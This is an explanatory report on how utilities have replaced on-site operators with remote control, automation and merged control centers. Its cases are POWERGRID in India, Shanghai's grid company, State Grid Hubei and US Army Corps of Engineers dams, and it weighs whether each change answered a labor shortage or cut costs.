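# Unstaffed Substations, Remotely Run Plants and Merged Control Centers as Responses to Labor Shortages

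## Unstaffed sites, remote control and the jobs that remain on site

Electricity substations, hydroelectric dams, water treatment plants and pipeline pumping stations have traditionally had operators on site, often around the clock. Over the past century, their owners have moved many of those operators into control centers, rooms where a few people monitor and operate one or more sites. A staffed site has an operator present around the clock or for stated hours. An unstaffed site normally has no operator present, although guards, inspectors and repair crews may visit. Some owners have gone further and merged several control centers into fewer, each covering more sites, which is called consolidation.

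Owners have reduced on-site staff sometimes because they could not find workers and sometimes because they preferred not to pay for them. How much this matters depends on what those workers could do there. A person on site can carry out an action, such as opening a valve, and can also stop an action that someone else has ordered or undo it afterwards. A step that cannot happen unless a person carries it out or allows it is called a human chokepoint, and how many of these remain is also disputed in debates about AI systems.

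The change is clearest at substations, which switch power lines in and out of service and raise or lower the voltage. The United States has over 79,000 transmission substations, according to *Sector Spotlight* (2023) from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Some substations are little more than a transformer and its switches.

### The path of a command

When an operator in a control center opens a circuit breaker, the heavy switch that interrupts a live circuit, at a substation fifty miles away, the command travels through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). This system carries measurements to the control room and commands back to the site. In the procedure described in *Supervisory Control* (Ahmad, 2026), the operator first selects the breaker on a screen. The system allows the selection only if the operator has authority over the breaker, nobody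 has blocked it for maintenance, and no other console is controlling it. A small confirmation window then opens.

Once the operator confirms, the SCADA server sends the command to the remote terminal unit (RTU), the on-site device that passes commands to the equipment and reports its state. In one arrangement, the RTU switches on an output channel, closing a small intermediate relay that drives the breaker. In newer installations, the RTU sends the message to a digital relay, and a contact in that relay operates the breaker. Interlocks, in wiring or in software, can block the command. After the breaker opens, the RTU reports the breaker's position as two binary digits. One combination means on, another means off, and the remaining two represent states that should not occur.

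Only one person takes part in that sequence, at a distance from the breaker, and an automatic controller can take that person's place. Corna and Oliveira (2025), in *Benefits of Implementing Control Authority in Substation Automation Systems*, describe how the international standard IEC 61850 sorts commands by origin. At the process level, field workers operate the switchgear by hand. The levels above it are the bay level (the devices for an individual circuit), the station level (a screen for the whole substation) and the remote level (the control center). Each of these upper levels can have both an operator and an automatic controller, and a number attached to every command shows which of them sent it. A controller at the remote level can, for example, restore breakers after a fault without an operator's command.

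A worker at the switchgear can use a physical key or toggle switch to make the digital relay reject every command that arrives over the network. The scheme does not block commands given by hand at the switchgear. This is local manual control, which means operating equipment on site with switches or levers that remote commands cannot override. The breaker cannot be operated remotely until someone at the site switches it back. If the key is in the remote position and the site is unstaffed, nobody is there to block remote commands.

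The network settings are a poor substitute for the key. Corna and Oliveira tested a relay set to obey only the bay level. It carried out commands from its own front panel and the local automatic controller, and rejected those from the station screen and the control center, whether a person or a program had sent them. In each configuration they tabulate, an operator and an automatic controller at the same level get the same treatment, so the settings govern where a command may come from, not whether a person sent it. The number attached to a command helps an engineer establish afterwards whether a person sent it, if the sending system was configured correctly.

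*Substation Circuit Breaker SCADA Cut-Over* (Stokes, 2018), an Idaho National Laboratory report, describes connecting one gas-filled breaker to a new RTU. The dispatcher closed the breaker from a console. A lineman then opened and closed it by hand at the substation, checking that the SCADA display showed each change. The RTU can also act before either of them does. If the gas pressure drops, the dispatcher gets an alarm. If it drops further, the RTU uses other devices to isolate the breaker from the grid, locks it out, and then notifies the dispatcher.

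### Protection relays act without people

Protection relays clear electrical faults without a human decision, whether or not a substation is staffed. A relay detects the fault and disconnects the equipment within a fraction of a second, before a person could read the dial. In Los Angeles, the operators' most important duty was to test circuits after the relays had opened them, according to Water and Power Associates' *Early Station Operations*, a history of the city's stations. The operators reconnected the circuits once it was safe.

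A misoperation occurs when a protection system fails to operate, operates late, or operates when it should not, and people contribute to many of these failures. The *2025 Misoperation Assessment* from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that oversee grid reliability in North America, counts 133 misoperations in its region in 2024, down from 277 in 2016. It attributes 39% of the cases over five years to human performance, which includes wrong settings, faulty logic or design, and errors left by crews, such as a test switch still open. In 2024, one error left by a crew kept a relay from disconnecting a generator during a fault. In the western grid, WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* gives a misoperation rate of 4.3% of all protection operations in the quarter, including six cases in which a relay tripped slowly or not at all during a fault.

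An operator in the building would have been too slow to prevent most of these, but having someone on site matters more afterward. ReliabilityFirst warns against routinely re-energizing equipment quickly without a thorough diagnosis, because the same misoperation may recur. A dispatcher can reclose a breaker remotely in seconds, but finding out why it opened may require a site visit.

### Monitoring, control and automatic operation

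Some unstaffed sites are only monitored remotely, not controlled. Remote monitoring means reading a site's measurements and alarms from elsewhere, while remote control means sending commands from elsewhere that move equipment on the site. Toronto had both by 1931. *Automatic and supervisory control of substations* (Ambuhl, 1931) reports that the utility fitted its moderate-sized distribution stations for automatic or supervisory control, while in certain small unattended stations a signaling system only alerted dispatchers when switches had opened.

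Automatic operation needs no operator, either on site or at a distance. A. G. Darling, writing on hydroelectric stations in General Electric Review's *Generation and Transmission* (1919), showed how it differs from remote control with two wiring diagrams. In one, an operator at a main station closes a switch to open the water gates of a smaller plant and then connects its generator to the line. In the other, a float in the water above the plant starts and stops the machinery at a set level.

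Many unstaffed substations had little remote control until recently. A conference abstract from the 1990s, *Intelligent devices simplify remote SCADA installations in substations*, attributes the slow spread of SCADA, especially at distribution voltages, to complicated wiring, incompatible equipment and high cost. At an unstaffed site without SCADA, someone still had to drive out to do any switching that the automatic devices did not. Removing the resident operator had therefore added travel time without ending the need for a person at the site. Installing remote control later ended that need, with no further change in staffing.

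### Degrees of presence and the work that needs hands

Several arrangements fall between keeping an operator in the building at all hours and sending people to a site only when something breaks. They differ mainly in how long it takes someone to reach a problem in person.

| Presence | What it means | When someone can reach the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Round the clock | An operator on site every hour of the year | Within minutes |
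| Day shift | An operator for stated hours | Within minutes by day, after travel at night |
| Daily visit | A worker checks the site once a day | At the visit, or after travel if an alarm sounds |
| Periodic inspection | Visits weekly, monthly or less often | After travel if an alarm sounds, otherwise at the next inspection |
| Call-out only | An off-site worker comes after an alarm or failure | After travel, and only if someone learns of the problem |

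Large substations have moved down this table. They were once staffed around the clock. *Realizing the Benefit of Substation Automation* (2024), from the engineering firm CHA, describes how inspections then went from weekly to every two weeks and finally to monthly. CHA would like utilities with good sensors to visit quarterly or half-yearly. It cites a utility that reviewed six months of inspection records from several hundred substations and found no significant problems. That is fair evidence that most visits turn up nothing, but six months is a short time to catch a rare failure. CISA wants regular visits because staff who come at varied times deter attackers.

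Inspectors look for oil leaks, overgrown vegetation, broken fences and failed lights. Cameras now do some of this work, and continuous gas monitors on transformers can reduce the need to draw oil samples by hand. The *Substation Physical Security* program at EPRI, the electric industry's research institute, is testing whether robots can show remote staff what is happening during an intrusion.

Repair and isolation are harder to move off site. Before rewiring the breaker that Stokes describes, linemen opened a switch in the panel that fed its control circuit, put a physical lock and a tag on the switch so that nobody could close it by accident, and checked that each cable was dead. They then moved the conductors to the new RTU one at a time and used a temporary jumper wire to simulate alarms. Fire crews also need a qualified person to confirm which equipment is dead before they go near it.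 The lock is a simple human chokepoint, but an unstaffed site has it only while a crew is there.

### The arithmetic of a round-the-clock post

A round-the-clock post must be filled for all 8,760 hours of the year. An employee on a 40-hour week has 2,080 paid hours, of which perhaps 1,800 remain for the post after holidays, sickness and training. Dividing 8,760 by 1,800 gives 4.87, or nearly five employees per post. APCO International's *Estimate Staffing For Coverage Positions*, a worksheet for emergency call centers, uses the same method, dividing the hours to cover by the net hours each employee can work. The result varies with national rules. *How many people does one 24/7 post need?*, a calculation for 2026 by the scheduling company Soon, gives 4.47 people in the United States and 6.15 in France.

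Removing one operator's seat removes about five jobs. Ten stations with one seat each need about 49 employees, while a two-seat control center that runs all ten stations needs about ten employees. Keeping one operator on duty at every transmission substation in CISA's count would take more than 380,000 people.

The same calculation shows why small crews are fragile. The federal power plants on the Missouri River have five operators each, about enough to staff one post around the clock. If one operator leaves, the other four must each work 2,190 hours a year to cover the post. If a second leaves and neither can be replaced locally, the remaining three must each work 2,920 hours, or 56 hours every week of the year, and the post may have to close.

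### How substations lost their operators

Engineers were already removing operators from substations before the First World War. Summerhayes (1913), in *Automatic substations*, described one in Detroit that supplied direct current for lighting and that operators ran entirely from a distant station. They started, loaded and stopped its machine through the cable that fed it power, so it needed no control wires. Allen and Taylor (1915), in *Automatically controlled substations*, went through the attendant's duties on electric railways one by one. They argued that the circuit changes he watched for could just as well operate a relay, and that reliable devices already protected the machines against overload and runaway.

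Railways adopted automatic substations quickly. The first went into service in 1914, and by the beginning of 1922 there were 142 sets of the equipment (Bale, 1923, *Discussion of application and economics of automatic railways substations*). High-voltage substations followed in the 1920s, when operators in some power plants began controlling nearby substations through a pair of matching control boards, one at each end (Smith, *A Brief History of Electric Utility Automation Systems*). Southern California Edison has run substations remotely since the late 1940s (T&D World, *SCE Makes Headway with Substation Automation*). *Centralized supervision of a 65 kilovolt power network* (1958) describes how two control stations used 10,000 telephone relays to operate 20 unattended substations that served coal mines and coking plants.

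Los Angeles was slower. Almost all its distributing stations were still staffed around the clock before the Second World War, and into the early 1950s the city's utility employed more than 1,000 station and power house operators, enough to fill roughly 200 round-the-clock posts at today's working hours. The utility began converting the staffed stations to remote control in the early 1950s and finished in the 1980s. Today's labor shortages cannot explain these conversions, though earlier shortages might.

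### Telling a shortage from a cost saving

The early engineers gave both motives, often together. Darling, whose employer sold automatic equipment, opened his 1919 article with rising labor costs and the "lower grades of labor" that power stations could get. He estimated that the equipment would pay for itself in saved wages in one to four years. Bale calculated a net saving of $13,900 a year from automatic substations in Cleveland, but he also wrote that the availability of labor had determined where a railway could put a manned station, and he mentioned the risk of losing operators to strikes. He based one estimate of the labor saving on two twelve-hour shifts and noted that the saving would be larger with three eight-hour shifts.

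An owner's stated reason is therefore only a starting point. It is more credible if the owner gave it before the decision, and less credible if it comes from a supplier or from a utility defending closures to a regulator. Vacancies are better evidence. A company that had advertised operators' jobs for months at the going wage and was filling the gaps with overtime had a shortage, though higher pay might have ended it.

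The order of events usually shows whether an owner automated a site because of a labor shortage or to save money. An owner that automates after posts have stood empty is responding to a shortage, while one that removes operators who were willing to stay is saving money, even if it cites a shortage. The motive is less clear when a company expects half its operators to retire within five years and cuts the posts early, so it has to be judged from retirement figures and the record of failed recruitment. CHA's case for fewer inspections is similarly ambiguous because it promises both lower labor costs and more time for highly trained staff to spend on critical work. Only a utility's list of unfilled jobs would show whether it reduced inspections to cut costs or to free up scarce staff.

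## Substations in India and Shanghai

Power Grid Corporation of India (POWERGRID) cited a shortage of staff as one of its reasons for remote control. The Indian government owns 51% of the company, whose lines provide about 84% of the country's capacity to move electricity between regions, according to POWERGRID's *Integrated Annual Report (FY 24-25)*. POWERGRID's *National Transmission Asset Management Centre (NTAMC)*, an undated outline written when the project was still a proposal, lists "lack of experienced manpower" as one pressure on the business, alongside competitive bidding for new lines and a demanding regulator. Communications equipment had become cheap enough to run substations from a distance. The company wanted to manage its network with the skilled workers it had and aimed to have only security staff on site at substations.

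Shanghai's grid company was at a later stage. It already supervised its large substations from seven central stations and has been merging those seven into three. Its parent is State Grid, which runs most of China's electricity network.

### How POWERGRID runs its substations

In the original design, operators in one national center would do all the switching. Staff in regional centers would coordinate maintenance and take over the switching if the national center failed. Repair crews would work from maintenance hubs, each responsible for three or four neighboring substations. POWERGRID planned to connect 192 substations this way, 120 in a first phase and 72 in a second.

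The company later moved the switching to the regions. According to POWERGRID's current description, operators in the regional centers control the substations, while staff at the national center in Manesar, in the state of Haryana, monitor the whole network, handle cybersecurity and take over from a regional center in an emergency. If the national center can't operate, a backup center in the southern city of Bengaluru can do all of its work. The eleven regional centers are in eleven different cities, and two of them share premises with the national center and the backup. Each regional center covers about 26 substations on average.

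By 2019, POWERGRID had also dropped the maintenance hubs from the project. The equipment still needs repair, so crews presumably travel from substations or regional offices instead.

After protection relays disconnect a faulty line, an operator at the regional center must decide whether to put it back in service. Devices at the substation save a disturbance record, a file of the voltages and currents just before and after the fault. The operator can fetch this file without sending anyone to the site, which POWERGRID says speeds up restoration. This partly addresses the objection to re-energizing equipment before anyone knows why it tripped. The record can show what kind of fault occurred and roughly how far along the line, but someone may still have to inspect the equipment to find a cracked insulator or a loose connection.

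The regional operators also coordinate with India's load despatch centers, the separate control rooms where staff balance supply and demand on the grid. When the two have to agree on a switching operation, someone at the despatch center also knows about the command, although neither person is at the substation.

Sensors now do some of the routine checks. Overheating or sparking inside a transformer breaks down its insulating oil, producing gases that dissolve in the oil. POWERGRID has connected gas sensors in its transformers to its own software, which tracks the gases centrally, according to T&D India's *Over 90 per cent of PGCIL's substations remotely managed* (2021). The company hopes to catch faults early enough to prevent sudden failures.

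POWERGRID's telecom subsidiary provides a dedicated network for operating the substations remotely. Much of its optical fiber runs inside the ground wire along the tops of the transmission towers, so a storm that brings down towers can cut a power line and a control link at the same time. The original design called for redundant links, with lines leased from other telecom companies where POWERGRID's own network did not reach.

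### From 242 substations to the whole network

POWERGRID began running all of its substations remotely about twelve years later than its chairman had promised. Infrastructure Today, an Indian trade magazine, reported that the chairman, R. N. Nayak, had said operators at Manesar would control all of them by 2013. The national center formally opened in April 2015. By March 2021 the company was running 242 of its 259 substations remotely, or 93%, having added eight in the previous year. By the end of March 2025, according to the annual report, it was running all 282 remotely. POWERGRID's website gives 285 for the same month, a difference too small to affect any of the calculations below.

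Of the increase of 40 between 2021 and 2025, 17 were substations still outside the system in 2021, and the other 23 came from network growth. Most of the conversion had therefore happened by 2021. Older substations caused part of the delay because workers had to fit new control equipment to conventional switchgear without taking it out of service.

The network has kept growing. POWERGRID's *Power Grid Corporation of India Ltd Directors Report* (2026) lists 291 substations at the end of March 2026, and The Free Press Journal's *POWERGRID Holds 37th AGM, Management Outlines Growth and Technology Plans* (2026) lists 292 at the end of July. The directors' account of the control centers doesn't update the number of substations run remotely, but it is probably at or close to 291, since the company was already running every substation remotely a year earlier. POWERGRID is replacing the control centers'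 equipment and has finished the work in its southern region.

Reliability has hardly changed. The transmission network was available 99.82% of the time in both 2020–21 and 2024–25, and 99.84% in 2025–26. These figures rule out a large decline as the last substations were converted, but they are weak evidence of the effect of removing operators, because most of the conversion came before 2021. Availability is also an average over the whole network, so a slow response to a serious failure at one remote site would barely change it.

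### Counting staffed places before and after

Nayak gave the best figure for the old staffing when he called having eight people at each substation a waste of manpower. He probably meant eight employees in all, not eight per shift. The Hindu's *Tangedco looks at remote maintenance of sub-stations* reports that Tangedco, Tamil Nadu's state utility, had to post at least two technical staff on each of three shifts even at a small 33-kilovolt substation. Keeping two people on duty at all hours takes 336 working hours a week, which requires seven employees working six eight-hour shifts each, or about eight to allow for leave.

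The other reading, eight people on every shift, is implausible. It would mean about 32 employees per substation, or some 9,000 for 282 substations. POWERGRID had 9,676 employees in March 2025, including its line crews, project engineers and managers.

The calculation below compares the system in March 2025 with the same 282 substations under the old arrangement. It rests on these assumptions:

- Every substation would have had eight operators filling two round-the-clock posts. That is four employees per post, fewer than the five used earlier for a 40-hour week, because it assumes a 48-hour week.
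- Each of the thirteen control rooms has between two and five round-the-clock posts. POWERGRID staffs the centers at all hours but does not publish the number of seats, so this range is a guess.
- Each maintenance hub serves three or four substations, as in the original design, and its crews work by day.
- Security guards do not count as operators.

| Workplace | Places | Round-the-clock posts | Operators |
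|---|---|---|---|
| Substations under the old arrangement | 282 | 564 | 2,256 |
| Control centers | 11 | 26 to 65 | 104 to 260 |
| Maintenance hubs, as designed | 71 to 94 | None | None |

On these assumptions, remote control eliminates 88% to 95% of the operators' posts and about 2,000 jobs. The number of posts assumed for each control room hardly affects this result. Even with ten posts in every room, the centers would need only 520 operators.

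With the hubs, technical staff would be at 82 to 105 places during working hours, compared with 282 before. At night they would be only at the eleven control centers, which might not be near a substation that had a problem. Staffing the hubs would also have offset some of the 2,000 jobs saved. With 94 hubs, the whole saving would disappear if each needed more than about 21 additional workers.

Because POWERGRID dropped the hubs, the number of places with technical staff by day could now be higher or lower than the design implied. The annual report describes all 282 substations as remotely operated, but this does not mean that they are all unstaffed. POWERGRID held 1,062 safety drills across its substations in 2024–25, an average of nearly four each, and both employees and contract workers took part, so people evidently still work at many of these sites. Operators elsewhere can now do the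 switching.

The original design would keep guards at the substations. Having one guard on duty at all hours at each substation would take about 1,130 people, more than four times the highest estimate for control room operators. A guard can report smoke, turn away an intruder or let a fire crew in, but cannot carry out a switching operation, block a remote command with the local key, or reverse such a command unless the company has trained and authorized the guard to use the switchgear.

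### A shortage of experience and a surplus of operators

Nayak's remark suggests that POWERGRID was not short of operators. If it had eight people at each substation and its chairman thought most of them unnecessary, those posts were filled. The company could still have been short of experienced people for a growing network. The network grew by 23 substations between 2021 and 2025, which under the old arrangement would have required 184 more operators, many of them in places where few people want to live. The original outline supports this reading, since it proposed to run the network with the skilled workforce already available.

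Employment figures are only modest evidence of the labor shortage. POWERGRID's own workforce, excluding its subsidiaries, fell from 9,258 in March 2021 to 8,590 in March 2024, while the number of substations it owned directly rose from 250 to 259. The company could have been struggling to replace people who left, or it could have been deliberately reducing its workforce. The workforce then grew by 1,086, or 13%, in the following year. This suggests that POWERGRID could recruit many people when it chose to, although the total includes temporary staff and does not show how many of the new employees had experience.

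The cost saving is small relative to POWERGRID's income. Employee costs are 5.6% of income, compared with about 20% for financing and 27% for depreciation. Another 2,000 employees at the current average cost would add roughly 5.4 billion rupees ($62 million) a year, a little over 1% of income. The saving could still matter in competitive bidding, where the company that asks for the lowest yearly payment wins the right to build a line.

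More recently, POWERGRID has reported a shortage of different skills. In *Transmission Demands an Agile Workforce*, a September 2025 interview in Power Line, its personnel director, Yatindra Dwivedi, said the company lacked trained professionals, especially in high-voltage direct current, smart grids, data analysis and offshore transmission. A substation operator would need substantial retraining to fill most of those jobs. Dwivedi also said that employees sent to difficult terrain and remote sites are harder to keep, which is a better argument for remote control than the skills shortage. He expected automation to reduce some routine roles and create others in data science and system design.

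The evidence suggests that POWERGRID had enough operators for its existing substations but too few experienced people to staff new ones the same way. Remote control let it avoid a future shortage and save money. Without vacancy figures from before 2013, nobody can tell how severe the shortage would have been.

Two state utilities have followed POWERGRID's example. One of them, Tangedco, did so because workers were reluctant to go to certain substations with poor transport, an official told The Hindu. The utility chose two new substations near Chennai, at Thervoy Kandigai and Ottiyambakkam, for remote operation. The official also complained that Tangedco still posted people at modern, automated substations, which was expensive and wasted their time. The official estimated that an older substation could be converted for a few hundred thousand rupees, so the cost of equipment was a minor obstacle.

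Madhya Pradesh's transmission company uses an existing substation, instead of a new control center, to run another remotely. In January 2025 it began running a 132-kilovolt substation at Madhotal from a larger one nearby in Jabalpur, according to Power Peak Digest's *MPPTCL begins remote monitoring of substations* (2025). It planned to convert three more old substations, including one in Bhopal and one in Indore. This arrangement keeps more staff near the equipment than POWERGRID's system does, because trained operators remain at one substation in each pair and can drive to the other.

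### Three control stations in Shanghai

Shanghai's grid company began building its new control stations in 2021 and planned to replace all seven central stations by 2026. ChinaNews' *Xintong Centralized Control Station Completed and Put into Operation in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the third, Xintong, went into service in January 2026. Xintong and the Yanggao and Wujiaochang stations together cover 139 substations at 220 kilovolts and above. The average control room now covers about 46 substations, up from 20.

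Xintong took over all the substations of the Huangdu and Sijing central stations and some from a third, Yuandong. A team of 18 people now monitors and operates 54 substations and directs emergency response. The same work previously took three teams totaling 36 people.

These figures evidently count whole teams, not the people on duty at one time. If each round-the-clock post takes five employees, a team of 18 can keep three or four people on duty, and a team of 36 could keep about seven. Each person on duty now watches about 15 substations, twice as many as before. That may be easy on an ordinary night, but when a storm trips lines at many substations at once, the same three or four people have to sort through all the alarms unless the company calls in more staff.

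The drop from 36 to 18 may also overstate the labor saved. ChinaNews describes the 18 as a monitoring team and the 36 as operational teams, and some of the central stations' staff may have gone out to the substations as well. If so, maintenance crews now do part of the old teams' work.

Even at face value, merging control rooms saves far fewer jobs than taking operators off sites. Xintong saved 18 jobs across 54 substations, or one for every three. If the other two stations saved jobs at the same rate, the merger would have saved about 46 across the city. By the estimate above, POWERGRID saved more than seven jobs at each substation. A utility that has already removed its site operators can save little more labor by merging its control rooms.

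The merger makes more substations depend on one control room. A fire, a software fault or a communications failure at Xintong could leave 54 large substations without their usual operators, compared with about 20 at an old central station. POWERGRID has a national center and a backup that can take over from a regional center. Shanghai's three stations could in principle cover for one another, but each would need enough spare staff and screens to handle dozens of unfamiliar substations.

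ChinaNews lists the company's development plan, government regulations and efficiency as reasons for the change, but not a labor shortage. The teams being replaced had 36 people, so the old posts were not vacant for lack of applicants. The change looks like a gain in productivity, although an aging workforce or a shortage of skilled technicians could have encouraged it without being mentioned in a news report about a new facility.

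### What robots, drones and remote permits replace

Machines have taken over most routine inspection at the Niushou substation in Xiangyang, in central China's Hubei province. China Daily's *State Grid Hubei Power Supply pilot injects smart efficiency across grid* (2024) reports that staff at a control station tens of kilometers away sent the instructions. Drones, track-mounted robots and high-definition cameras then surveyed the equipment indoors and outdoors, while digital meters supplied the readings. Software searched the results for defects and wrote a report.

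People still start the inspection and decide what to do about the report. The weak point is a defect that the software misses, because it is possible that nobody will look at that part of the equipment again until a crew visits for another reason. An experienced inspector might notice an odd smell or an unfamiliar hum that is not on any checklist. But a drone can view the top of a structure from close by, and a camera can repeat the same view every day, which makes slow changes visible.

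In Shanghai, the staff at Xintong can send robots and drones around the substations and adjust the lighting and air conditioning from their desks. At the 500-kilovolt Sanlin substation, one of the robots inspects gas-insulated switchgear, whose live parts are sealed inside metal enclosures. A human visitor would also see little more than casings and gauges, so using a robot there loses less information than it would in an open-air yard.

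These robots provide only remote monitoring and cannot tighten a connection, top up insulating gas or turn a switch from remote to local. Replacing an inspector with a robot removes someone who could act on what they saw, even if the inspector's instructions were only to look and report. A worker who found a breaker leaking gas could stay beside it, keep others away and block remote commands to it while the control center decided what to do.

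Remote work permits replace a different kind of visit. A permit formally allows a crew to start work on a particular piece of equipment once someone has confirmed that it is disconnected and safe. Shanghai's staff can now process permits remotely, and the system identifies the people and vehicles that arrive and controls their access to the site. As long as a person has to approve the permit, approval can still hold up work. That person is no longer at the substation and relies on the crew and the instruments to know the state of the equipment. A crew still has to test the equipment and lock it out on site.

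### The plan for 90 substations in Xiangyang

Xiangyang's power company finished converting Niushou in November 2024 and announced that it would extend automated inspection to 90 substations by the end of 2026. It expected this to save 6,212 inspection visits a year, or 69 per substation, counting each inspector's visit separately. If inspectors always went in pairs, each substation was getting a visit about every ten days.

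The company put the time saved at about 1,200 hours a year. That is less than 12 minutes per person-visit, or two-thirds of one employee's working year across all 90 substations. The figure almost certainly excludes travel, since the control station is tens of kilometers from Niushou. If each person-visit took three hours including the drive, the plan would save about 18,600 hours a year, or the work of ten people. Saving ten salaries still might not cover the cost of the robots, drones, cameras and upkeep at 90 substations. The stronger case for the equipment is that it can inspect far more often than once every ten days.

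The project's deadline is the end of December 2026, so both savings figures are still forecasts from the company running it. The company cited efficiency, economy and the need to keep the grid stable as wind and solar power grew in the region as its reasons for the project. As in Shanghai, a shortage of inspectors was not one of the stated reasons.

POWERGRID is at an earlier stage with robots. In 2025–26, the company and the engineering institute IIT Kanpur received a patent for an all-terrain substation inspection robot, which POWERGRID calls India's first. Drones surveyed more than 8,500 of its transmission towers that year, and software trained on drone images checked towers for defects. POWERGRID has given its inspectors a mobile app for recording what they find in substations, so people still inspect them in person.

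Heavy repairs remain manual work. In the same year, POWERGRID's own staff repaired three transformers and reactors. At one substation, a crew saved time and money by replacing a winding in a 315-megavolt-ampere transformer on site. At the company's skill development centers, young people learn to erect transmission towers and string the lines between them.

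## Federal dams in the United States

The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds and runs many of the country's dams and river locks, operates 75 hydroelectric plants. They produce almost a third of American hydropower, according to Fourman (2026) in *Building Infrastructure*. Like POWERGRID, the Corps has moved much of its control work off site, but its managers have mainly cited the price of their power as the reason. Before the current dispute over remote operation, consultants calculated how much the Corps would save by removing operators from six plants, and listed those operators' duties besides running the machinery.

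### Six plants on the Missouri River

The Corps' Omaha District hired the engineering firm Black & Veatch to study Fort Peck in Montana, Garrison in North Dakota, and Oahe, Big Bend, Fort Randall and Gavins Point in South Dakota. Water Power Magazine's account of the study is undated, so its crew sizes and costs are historical figures that may not match the plants today.

Each plant had five operators to fill one round-the-clock post. Another five controllers staffed a regional control center, which shared the control room at Gavins Point. On a normal weekday, the regional controller ran each of the other plants for only two hours, or four if the maintenance crew was away. This let the local operator leave the control room to inspect the plant or fix a problem.

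Staff at a reservoir control center scheduled the water releases. The Western Area Power Administration (WAPA), the federal agency that sells the electricity, converted the schedule into a power output, and operators then ran the generators to match it.

Each generator had three control modes. In "remote auto", a person ran it through the plant's SCADA system, from a workstation in the plant or at the regional center. In "local auto", an operator ran it from control boards in the plant's control room, and the SCADA system could not control it. In "local manual", the operator used switches on the generator's own control board, which locked out both the SCADA system and the control room switches. An operator who had lost the SCADA system, or no longer trusted it, could use either local mode but had to be in the plant to do so.

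### The price of each operator

The consultants compared the existing crews with three smaller ones. With each smaller crew, the regional center would run all six plants around the clock with ten controllers, a supervisor and a support engineer. The costs in the table come from NS Energy's *Table 1*, from the same study, and are based on the center moving to Oahe. The last column is a new calculation that includes $2.08 million of essential maintenance, which the published payback times leave out.

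| Operators at each plant | Total staff | Yearly saving | Share of yearly cost | Published payback | Payback with maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five (existing) | 30 | None | None | None | None |
| Two | 24 | $582,238 | 14.5% | 4.7 years | 8.3 years |
| One | 18 | $1,173,724 | 29.2% | 2.3 years | 4.1 years |
| None | 12 | $1,431,135 | 35.6% | 1.9 years | 3.4 years |
| One at two plants, two at four (recommended) | 22 | $779,400 | 19.4% | 3.5 years | 6.2 years |

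The existing total is 30 rather than 35, probably because the regional controllers also served as the operators at Gavins Point.

Almost all of the omitted maintenance cost, $1.95 million, was for updating fire and security systems. The consultants thought the district should do this work whether or not it removed the operators. That is a fair reason to leave the cost out, but an unstaffed plant depends more on its fire alarms because nobody is there to notice a fire. If the district would have put off the work at staffed plants, the longer payback times are the better estimate.

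Going from two operators per plant to one saved about $98,600 for each job, but going from one to none saved only about $42,900, probably because of overtime. With no operators, maintenance workers would have had to spend at least 25 extra hours a week on call-outs and other operating duties. The article doesn't specify whether that means 25 hours per plant or in total, but it is probably per plant. Across all six plants, the second step saved about $334,000 a year less than the first. If overtime accounts for that difference, it cost $43 an hour if each plant needed 25 hours a week, but an implausible $257 an hour if the plants shared 25 hours.

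The consultants therefore recommended keeping some operators. Gavins Point and Big Bend, which were simpler to run, would have one each, and the other four plants would have two each. These operators would inspect the plant, do the switching and write clearances, which confirm that a machine is isolated and safe to work on. They would mostly work the same hours as the maintenance crews. This arrangement would save just over half as much as removing all the operators.

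At night, the plants would have depended on calling in operators. Some were black start plants, which can start without outside power and help restart the grid after a blackout. WAPA estimated that these plants would need 30 to 45 minutes to be ready to put power back on their lines, and the consultants concluded that an operator could take up to an hour to arrive. The one-hour limit also met the requirement of NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. But an operator who took the full hour would arrive 15 to 30 minutes after the plant was ready. An hour is also hard to meet in the northern plains in winter, when the storm that blacked out the grid may have blocked the roads.

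The consultants considered three places for the enlarged control center. Omaha would have made the program more visible to the public and management, but it was WAPA's last choice because the center would not be in a power plant. Gavins Point was the cheapest. The consultants chose Oahe, at an extra cost of about $33,000 a year, partly because it was the most important of the six plants to the grid and partly because one of the two controllers on duty might be able to leave the desk and deal with a critical alarm in the plant. Apart from these two controllers at Oahe, the six plants would have had no operators at night.

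### What else the operators did

Because the plants were always staffed, people nearby had come to rely on the operators for help unrelated to electricity. Operators sheltered residents and campers in severe weather, kept track of people who had filed plans for river trips, listened to the marine radio and responded when boats capsized in the fast water below the dams. They also recorded a daily telephone message about river flows for fishermen and answered calls for the Corps' rangers at all hours.

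Garrison had the heaviest obligations. It was the only source of water, and the primary and backup source of power, for the city of Riverdale and a national fish hatchery. The hatchery kept its pallid sturgeon warm with electric heat, so a long outage in winter could kill them. Operators at Garrison also did switching for the Western Area Power Administration (WAPA) at a substation five miles away. Operators at Big Bend controlled a campground's drinking water by hand.

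The consultants did not estimate the cost of any of this. Some of it would have been cheap to replace, since a computer can record flows or send weather readings. River rescue is much harder to reassign. A worker who arrives an hour after a call-out can't save someone in the water, so the district would have needed local rescuers who could get there as quickly as the operator. An oil leak could also spread for longer before anyone noticed it.

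At the end of the article, the district was still planning to review these services and decide which were its responsibility. It is unclear which staffing option, if any, the district adopted.

### Cheaper power in the Southeast

The Corps' plans for its southeastern plants began with complaints about price. Cromartie (2019), in *Mobile District Operations Division Hydropower Reorganization*, compared the price of the Corps' power in Georgia, Alabama and South Carolina, $51.75 a megawatt-hour, with $20 to $30 for energy from gas turbines. The figures came from a 2016 presentation in which a customer urged the Corps to cut costs at once instead of waiting for gas prices to rise. Operations and maintenance made up only about 30% of costs, but they were the only part the Corps could change.

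Removing operators could not have closed that gap. In 2016, operations took about 15% of the revenue from the region's federal power, and maintenance took about 12%. Even if the Corps had eliminated both costs, the price would have fallen only to about $38. The comparison is rough because customers were also paying for guaranteed capacity at peak demand, but it shows that staffing was a small part of the problem.

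Several of the Mobile District's plants already had no operators of their own. Cromartie's staff lists for Allatoona, Buford and West Point include electricians and mechanics but no shift operators, so people at other plants presumably ran them. Across the district's eight plants, only 19 of about 95 jobs were for shift operators, including one trainee.

The Savannah District chose a different arrangement for its three plants on the Savannah River. Tickner (2015), in *Savannah District Update*, described a system in which any plant could operate the other two. The control room would still be inside a plant, and if one control room failed, the district could use another. The project had $14.98 million in funding from the district's power customers, more than a consultant's early estimate of $10.5 million. Tickner expected the full system to be available by the end of 2017.

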